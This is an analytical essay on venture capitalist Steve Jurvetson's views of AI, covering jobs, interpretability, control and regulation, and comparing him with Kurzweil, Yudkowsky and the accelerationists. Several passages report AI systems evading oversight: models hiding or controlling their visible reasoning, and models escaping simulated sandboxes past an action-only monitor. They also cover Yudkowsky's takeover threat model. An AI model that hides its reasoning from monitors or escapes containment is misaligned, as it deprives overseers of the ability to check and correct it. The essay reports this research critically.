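According to a July 2025 summary of his views, Jurvetson thought robot uprisings unlikely and saw job loss as the real challenge. He put this more strongly in the April 2026 Stanford video, where he described a good scenario in which machines do all the work people don't enjoy, and a bad one in which society has to get there with a "complete lack of any regulatory or policy perspective" on how to do it. He asked how people would retrain, and how they would find meaning in a world where humans are not the best at anything.

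His main example was driving. He said that just under 19% of people in full-time work drive a vehicle for a living, and that all of those jobs would disappear within 20 years. He gave no source for the figure. He excluded subsistence farmers, which suggests he meant the whole world. In the United States, drivers hold only about 3% of jobs. A large share of today's drivers would retire within 20 years, so the shock would be much smaller than if the jobs disappeared in five.

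So far, the damage has appeared instead among young workers in occupations such as software development and customer service. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but a wider employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which uses payroll records, puts their relative decline in employment at 19%, up from 13% in the first version a year earlier. Older workers in the same occupations fared much better. If this continues, AI will first hurt people trying to get their first office job, and retraining schemes for middle-aged drivers won't help them.

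Economists increasingly share his complaint about policy. In July 2026, sixteen Nobel laureates joined a call to prepare for AI's economic effects. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that the end of labour scarcity would threaten social organisation, income distribution and democratic stability. They propose ways for rich countries to protect themselves in case human expertise loses its value, and regret that not all countries could afford them. Their essay and a chapter by Jurvetson both appear in the second volume of the Digitalist Papers, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2025) presented in December 2025. Jurvetson also worries about poor countries, but his suggestions for them, mainly philanthropy and cheap generic medicines, would provide far less than an income.

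### One trained person

Jurvetson began to worry about bioterrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Building a weapon of mass destruction used to take the resources of a state. He concluded, from looking into the subject and from companies he had invested in, that synthetic biology could let one person with a college education in the field build one. He asked government officials who ran simulations of such attacks what the defence was, and their only answer was that they hoped nobody would do it.

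At the time this gave him no comfort. He later saw some truth in it, because terrorist groups seem to struggle to recruit people to spread a contagious disease among the innocent. But when Ferriss asked how he had convinced himself, he said he hadn't.

He was right not to be convinced, because recruitment is a problem for groups and he was afraid of an individual acting alone. The FBI concluded that one army microbiologist, acting alone, sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The microbiologist had decades of training and a military laboratory, and anthrax doesn't spread from person to person, but no organisation had to recruit him.

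### Design and evolution

Jurvetson's doubts about controlling AI predate these worries about jobs. He set them out in a short 2006 essay in MIT Technology Review, *Technology Design or Evolution?*, and in a longer version on his blog. He asked how anyone would build a very complex system, such as an AI more intelligent than people, and saw two routes that are hard to combine.

One is design. Engineers can predict and control a designed system, and because they understand its parts they can use them again elsewhere. But he thought designed systems break easily and had so far solved only simple problems. He noted that Microsoft Word was larger than the human genome. (This works only if one counts just the small part of the genome that codes for proteins. The whole of it, at two bits per letter, is about 775 megabytes.)

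The other route is evolution, in the broad sense of repeating a simple procedure many times and keeping what works. He included the training of neural networks, where a program repeatedly adjusts millions of numbers to reduce errors and nobody decides what each number is for. Evolved systems are robust and adaptable in familiar surroundings. Biological evolution is also the only proof that an algorithm can produce something more complex than what it started from, so he saw evolution in the broad sense as the promising route to superhuman intelligence.

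The drawback of evolving a system is what he called subsystem inscrutability. We may know exactly how we evolved the system without knowing how it works inside, in which case we know it only by its inputs and outputs. Engineers can't improve its insides using their usual intuitions, can't divide it into parts without extensive reverse-engineering, and can't move a part into another evolved system unless the two systems evolved together.

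His example was a number-sorting program that the computer scientist Danny Hillis had evolved. Hillis started with random programs, tested how well each one sorted, and bred new programs from the best. The result worked well, but its code was mysterious. Jurvetson thought that if Hillis had reverse-engineered it, he would have learned little about evolved systems in general. In fact Hillis did try, and what he found supports Jurvetson's point better than Jurvetson's own version of the story. Hillis wrote in *The Pattern on the Stone* (1998) that he had examined the instructions carefully and could find no explanation simpler than the instructions themselves.

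To explain why, he drew on the work of the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who studies what happens when a computer applies very simple rules over and over. In Wolfram's Rule 30, each cell in a row is black or white depending on the three cells above it. The rule covers only eight cases, yet the pattern becomes so intricate that nobody knows a general way to find a distant row without working out all the rows before it. Jurvetson thinks evolution and training are like this, and he told an audience at Google in 2010 that there is no way to "reverse evolve" a neural network.

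I'd accept that about the process.

That may well be true of the process, but it doesn't follow that the product is beyond understanding. Nobody can rerun the evolution of the heart, yet doctors know that it is a pump, what each valve does and how to replace one. Jurvetson partly allows for this on his blog, where he says the problem is worst in "information networks". Brains and neural networks may be harder to understand than hearts, but we have to find that out by examining them rather than infer it from Wolfram's argument.

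Jurvetson concluded that an evolved AI would be "an alien intelligence", and that understanding it might take as much effort as understanding the human brain. In the magazine, he asked whether people could build one and still "maintain an element of control", and on the blog he added "or even a bias toward friendliness". He also doubted on the blog that anyone would stop to reverse-engineer each stage, since code would evolve so quickly and the knowledge would be of so little use. "We would let the process of improvement continue," he wrote. Neither passage is in the magazine, which had limited his word count, so the cuts may not mean much. But the prediction that nobody would stop is the more disturbing one, because it depends on people being in a hurry and would hold even if the machine were perfectly understandable.

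### Has anyone opened the box?

Researchers have reverse-engineered some trained networks. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) describes a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after reaching a fixed limit. The network represented numbers as positions on circles and added them by rotation, a method nobody had taught it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) later reported a closely related method in three much larger language models. Jurvetson thought reverse-engineering would not provide this kind of general lesson.

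In 2018, Jurvetson said he couldn't tweak a few neurons in a finished network to make it speak French. He repeated his view to This Week in Startups in October 2025, saying that nobody can draw a box around the English-speaking part of a network or the part that does maths. Seven months earlier, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had come close to doing both in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced how it added two numbers, with one path estimating the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. They also changed the language of its answers by suppressing the internal features for one language and activating those for another.

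But the same work also gives him some support. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and those explanations covered only part of what the model was doing. Many features were shared between languages, so the parts that handle English can be only partly separated from the rest. Jurvetson's prediction that people would build the next system before they understood the last one has also held up well, since Anthropic had already released a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by the time the researchers published.

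His claim about reusing parts has held up less well. Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joined a network trained to recognise images to a separately trained language model. They used a single layer of numbers to translate the image network's output into input for the language model. They trained this layer without first having to understand how either network worked inside, and with some further training the combination could answer questions about pictures. Jurvetson might have suggested this solution himself, since he puts so much faith in training.

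A reader of his 2006 blog post suggested another solution, which was to make the evolving system pass information through fixed interfaces so that people could see what each part was doing. Jurvetson doubted that this would leave it powerful enough, and said that if the walls between parts were at all loose, "life will find a way". He described a circuit that engineers had evolved on a reconfigurable chip. It beat all the others but stopped working when they took it out of the room. After a long investigation, they found that it had been using radio signals to draw on its neighbours' computing power. The story supports both sides, because the circuit got around its walls, but the engineers only learned how by reverse-engineering it.

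AI developers have since tried something like the reader's idea. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a chance to check it. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and that they have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. These findings are the strongest recent evidence for Jurvetson's pessimism, because checking the written reasoning is becoming less reliable and the institute says other methods can't yet fully replace it.

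### Raising a teenager

At first, Jurvetson was not put off by AI that people cannot understand. In *Intelligence Inside*, his account of the AI chip company Nervana, he presented software that exceeds human understanding as a great advance in engineering. In 2018, he told Ferriss that training a network was more like raising a teenager than programming, and that the result was "a little out of control". He made the comparison again in *AI and the Universal Innervation of the Economy* (2026), calling AI development "more akin to parenting a teenager than intelligent design".

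His conclusions have hardened, however. In 2006 he said it was not yet clear whether people could keep control of an evolved AI. In October 2025 he said that efforts to make AI interpretable "may never work", and by April 2026 he was saying that safety, control and interpretability were things "we will never have". Interpretability research made real progress over those twenty years, so it's odd that he became more certain it would fail.

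The comparison with a teenager is a good warning against expecting proofs of safety. But AI developers can copy a model, put the copies through the same situation a thousand times, record every signal inside them and restore last week's version if something goes wrong. A parent can't do any of this with a teenager. On the other hand, a badly trained model, unlike a badly raised teenager, may be talking to millions of people at once.

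Jurvetson wants regulators to rely on "parenting and policing". Developers would raise each model as well as they can, and filters would block dangerous questions and answers. He ridiculed a California bill, apparently SB 1047 from 2024, for initially requiring companies to prove safety before they started training. He exaggerated, because the original text let developers train a model without vouching for its safety in advance, as long as they took precautions such as being able to shut it down. His own proposal is closer to alignment than he admits. Choosing what a model learns and correcting it when it behaves badly are ways to make it do what its makers intend, though without a guarantee.

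He objects to one common form of correction, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. He calls it "mind control" and says it cripples a model's ability to reason. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) doesn't show the clear drop in performance that would support this claim. On a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Its estimates of how likely it was to be right did become less accurate, but that is a much smaller harm than he describes.

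His other objection is political. If Western companies could align AI with their values, authoritarian governments could align it with theirs, and he thinks most people live under such governments. He prefers Musk's idea of an AI that seeks the truth. But someone still has to decide what counts as seeking the truth and train the model to do it, so the same problem remains. Jurvetson also had a financial interest in Musk's approach, as an investor in xAI.

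His doubts about robot uprisings fit his view that today's AI lacks agency. He compared it to C-3PO, the clever, talkative robot in *Star Wars*, which does what others ask and has no plans of its own. This is only partly reassuring, because a person can give an AI a plan. When the UK AI Security Institute told models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models were more likely than older ones to get past a monitor that could see only their actions.

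In an unsigned comment under his 2010 post, someone who appears to be Jurvetson also argues that nobody need fear a "hard take off", in which an AI rapidly improves itself beyond human control. The writer reasons that if intelligence can come only from long training, even a brilliant AI would have to wait for its successor to train. This would slow the process, but how much depends on the speed of computers. On Jurvetson's own figure of one doubling a year, and if the work can be spread over more chips, a training run that takes a year today would take eleven days on the same budget in five years.

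## How does his view compare with singularitarian and accelerationist views?

Jurvetson took his chart and much of his picture of the future from Kurzweil. In his December 2025 talk, he called Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* "the Bible" for an audience like the Foresight Institute's. Kurzweil is the best-known singularitarian. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to pass human intelligence and transform the world, and they think we should prepare for that or bring it about. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea famous in a 1993 essay. *Vico's Singularity* traces both sides of Silicon Valley's argument over AI to Vinge. One side expects AI to carry humanity to the stars, and the other expects it to crush us on its way there.

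### Kurzweil: people merge with machines

In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil reduced his theory of progress to a simple model in which computing power is proportional to the stock of knowledge *W*, and knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. So d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, and knowledge grows exponentially. He added that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so *k* rises too and the growth becomes double exponential.

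Both assumptions matter for Jurvetson. The first is that each addition to knowledge raises computing power as much as the last. If computing power rose only with the square root of knowledge, knowledge would grow with the square of time, far slower than any exponential. The second makes spending a cause of the upward bend in Kurzweil's curve, whereas Jurvetson says the trend doesn't depend on the economy.

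Kurzweil's date for AGI started with an estimate of the brain's computing speed. In his 1999 book, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach that speed by 2019, and machines to match people by 2029, once researchers had worked out the software. The hardware is behind his schedule. Nvidia's top gaming card of 2025 cost $2,000, or about $1,000 in 1999 money, and reached roughly a sixth of that speed, even counting very short 4-bit calculations. AI advanced anyway because developers run it on thousands of chips at once, so the 2029 date looks good today, though not for the reasons he gave.

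In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his predictions of AGI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He expects tiny robots in the brain to start connecting people to the cloud during the 2030s. He relies mainly on this connection to address the problem of control, reasoning that an AI that is part of us would not be our rival. In 2005 he had conceded that no purely technical defence would hold against a greater intelligence.

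Jurvetson is vaguer about what will become of humans. On his blog in 2006 he wrote that humans "are not the end point of evolution" and that we are inserting ourselves into the process. That could mean that humans merge with machines or that machines replace them, and he didn't say which. The good future he described in April 2026, in which machines "do our bidding", is more conventional. It fits poorly with his favourite comparison, of AI to teenagers, because teenagers often disobey their parents.

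Jurvetson sounded most like Kurzweil at the end of the Foresight talk. After data centres in orbit, he proposed a launcher on the Moon that would shoot locally made solar panels into space, ultimately aiming for "the original Foresight dream of computronium everywhere". Computronium is matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and at his first Foresight meetings he had heard people discuss making it out of Jupiter. Kurzweil also expects intelligence to spread through the matter of the universe. When the moderator joked "What could possibly go wrong?", Jurvetson answered "Exactly", but this was banter at the end of a short talk and shouldn't be taken as a position.

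### Yudkowsky: the same premise, the opposite conclusion

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, at first wanted the singularity as soon as possible, and in 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute to build superhuman AI. He soon decided that such an AI would not be kind by default and that someone had to design its goals first. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), he proposed a system that treats its current goals as an imperfect guess at what its makers meant. A programmer's correction then counts as information about the real goal, so the AI has no reason to resist it.

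Yudkowsky and Kurzweil both spoke at a singularity conference at Stanford in May 2006, and Jurvetson's essay on design and evolution drew on online discussion of it. Two years later, in a chapter on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky considered much the same choice of methods and warned that neural networks are opaque and that evolved programs don't reliably preserve the goal their makers selected for. Jurvetson had made similar observations but still thought evolution was the promising route. He was right about which method would work, which was terrible news for Yudkowsky, who thought nobody could make that method safe.

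Yudkowsky's current position follows from that. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that developers grow AI systems instead of crafting them, so they can't choose what goals a system ends up with. They expect any superhuman AI built with anything like present methods to kill everyone, without hatred, as it uses the world's resources for something else. They give no date, and they want an international treaty to stop the work. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should be ready to bomb a rogue data centre.

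Jurvetson agrees with Yudkowsky that developers grow AI systems, that nobody understands them and that nobody will be able to prove them safe. They disagree about what happens after a mistake. "The best you can do is make a better one next time," Jurvetson said in April 2026, because developers learn from the process of making AI and not from the finished product. Yudkowsky's main argument is that developers may not get another chance after a mistake with a superhuman AI.

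So far, developers have always been able to try again when an AI system went wrong. But they could still switch off every system they corrected, so this record is weak evidence about an AI that can outwit them. Jurvetson's best reply is that current AI has no goals of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that training a system to finish long, difficult tasks also teaches it to pursue goals persistently, and companies now train AI agents for such tasks. Since Jurvetson expects AI far beyond human ability within a few years, he needs a better answer than that developers can try again.

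### The accelerationists

Accelerationists want to develop technology, and AI above all, as fast as possible with few restraints. The best-known statement of this view comes from another venture capitalist, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) argues that technology is the only perpetual source of growth and that markets are the best way to direct it. He says technology and markets together form a "techno-capital machine", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, in which the best ideas win and combine to make better ones. He cites Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and calls for "conscious and deliberate propulsion" to make sure it comes true.

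Jurvetson would recognise most of that. Andreessen's manifesto lists Kurzweil, Stephen Wolfram and the physicist David Deutsch among its "patron saints", and Jurvetson draws on all three. But he has less reason than Andreessen to be an accelerationist. If two world wars and the Depression couldn't slow the exponential curve, a regulator probably can't either, and nobody needs to push it. Andreessen thinks bad ideas can stop progress, and nuclear power, which he cites, is a fair example. Jurvetson's own failed forecast of pilotless airliners supports Andreessen's view, since regulators were among the obstacles.

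The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes how a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in May 2022. The name is a joke at the expense of effective altruism, a movement that includes many people worried about AI. Jezos said in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), "we decided to troll them a bit". Forbes later identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google.

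In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord (2022) base effective accelerationism (e/acc) on thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy. In their account, life does this well, intelligence helps life do it better, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. They conclude that people should follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up.

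*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* cites a result, due partly to the chemist Gavin Crooks, that compares a process with the same process run backwards. The forward version is more likely by a factor of e^(*W*/*kT*), where *W* is the work wasted as heat, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. This explains why a process that wastes a lot of energy rarely reverses, but it doesn't show that the future that burns the most energy is the likeliest. Even if it did, nobody would be obliged to help bring that future about. One reader of the notes imagined a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back.

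Jurvetson is also fond of cosmic language. He told This Week in Startups that the curve was "almost cosmologically bizarre" and that the point of life might be an ever-expanding understanding of the universe. He expresses wonder at these ideas but doesn't derive a duty from them.

The accelerationists also disagree about the place of humans in the future. Andreessen wants at least 50 billion people and says that "all the machines work for us". The e/acc notes declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and Jezos considers himself a post-humanist who thinks intelligence must leave biology behind to reach the stars. Even so, Andreessen put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of saints, and 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* noted that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle.

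| | What drives progress? | When does AGI come? | What becomes of humans? | Is alignment a real problem? | What should governments do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Each technology speeds up the next | 2029 | They merge with AI | Yes, but manageable | Restrict a few dangerous uses |
| Yudkowsky, now | AI research, unless governments stop it | No date | They die if anyone builds superhuman AI with current methods | Yes, and unsolved | Ban it by treaty |
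| Andreessen | Technology and markets | No date | They multiply and stay in charge | No | Leave AI to the market |
| e/acc notes | Thermodynamics and competition | No date | Intelligence outgrows biology | They dismiss "AGI alarmists" | Avoid top-down control |
| Jurvetson | Recombined ideas and cheaper computing | Within a few years, except for agency | At best, machines free them from dull work | Yes, but nobody can solve it | Police AI and plan for job loss |

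### Jobs, inequality and climate

Jurvetson disagrees with Andreessen most clearly about work. Andreessen thinks a basic income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state", while in 2018 Jurvetson wanted to experiment with one. Kurzweil is closer to Jurvetson, having predicted that same year that rich countries would have a basic income by the early 2030s. Andreessen doesn't reject all welfare, and writes that profits and a system that "protects the vulnerable" go together, but he doesn't expect technology to leave many people without work.

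His reason is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is best at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others, because their time is limited. He says this guarantees high employment in a free market at any level of technology. But AI can be copied. If it can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. If the price of computing halves every year, as Jurvetson thinks, that limit falls to about 16 cents in five years. People could still find work that AI does badly or that customers want from a human, but comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Jurvetson expects AI and robots to do every job, which is a more consistent position.

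Andreessen and Jurvetson disagree just as directly about inequality. Andreessen lists the claim that technology increases inequality among the "lies" at the start of his manifesto, whereas Jurvetson ranked inequality among his three biggest worries. Andreessen relies on Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. That is good evidence that most of the gains go to others, which Jurvetson's picture of a few winners tends to leave out. But even a 2% share could still increase inequality. If AI created $10 trillion of value, 2% would be $200 billion, and a few hundred people might own most of it.

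Jurvetson and Andreessen differ less on climate than their language suggests. Andreessen lists "sustainability" among the names for a campaign of demoralisation, while Jurvetson feared that warming could stop the ocean currents. Yet both want far more clean energy, and both think opposition to nuclear power was a disastrous mistake. Jurvetson told This Week in Startups that nobody should be burning coal or gas. Andreessen expects cheap, abundant energy to take care of the environment, so he doesn't call for giving up any particular fuel.

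### What governments should do

Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He has since funded the cause, and in 2025 his firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that backs candidates opposed to strict AI rules. On 1 January 2026 the firm also reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2023), a podcast on the manifesto. That July it published *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), in which Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, made a similar case, arguing that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it.

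Verdon agrees about regulation but worries more about who holds power. In Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), he discussed why open-source AI, which anyone can download and run, doesn't need regulating, and whether Americans should have a "Second Amendment for AI". His company, Extropic, makes chips that use random electrical noise to run AI on much less energy, and it unveiled its first hardware in October 2025. Like Jurvetson with Mythic, he is betting on a successor to the GPU.

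Some of Jurvetson's remarks would fit in the manifesto. He told the Foresight Institute that "democracies and deregulated environments" achieve more change because they have less regulatory capture (where an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests) and "less of the big getting bigger". He was explaining where start-ups do well, though, not proposing an AI policy. He told This Week in Startups that he had yet to meet a regulator or politician who understood how AI development differs from ordinary engineering.

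But Jurvetson doesn't oppose all rules, since he has called for "parenting and policing." He also wants a policy for the transition to a world without work. In April 2026 he said, "Someone has to think about this. I promise you short-term politicians are not." Andreessen probably wouldn't ask for such a policy, because he doesn't expect work to disappear.

In the October 2025 interview, the December talk and the April 2026 video, Jurvetson mentioned neither effective accelerationism nor a pause in AI development. Kurzweil, by contrast, declined to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, arguing that its criterion was too vague and that anyone who stopped might fall behind those who didn't. Jurvetson proposes filters that might block instructions for making a weapon, but they would not help the drivers whose jobs he expects to disappear.
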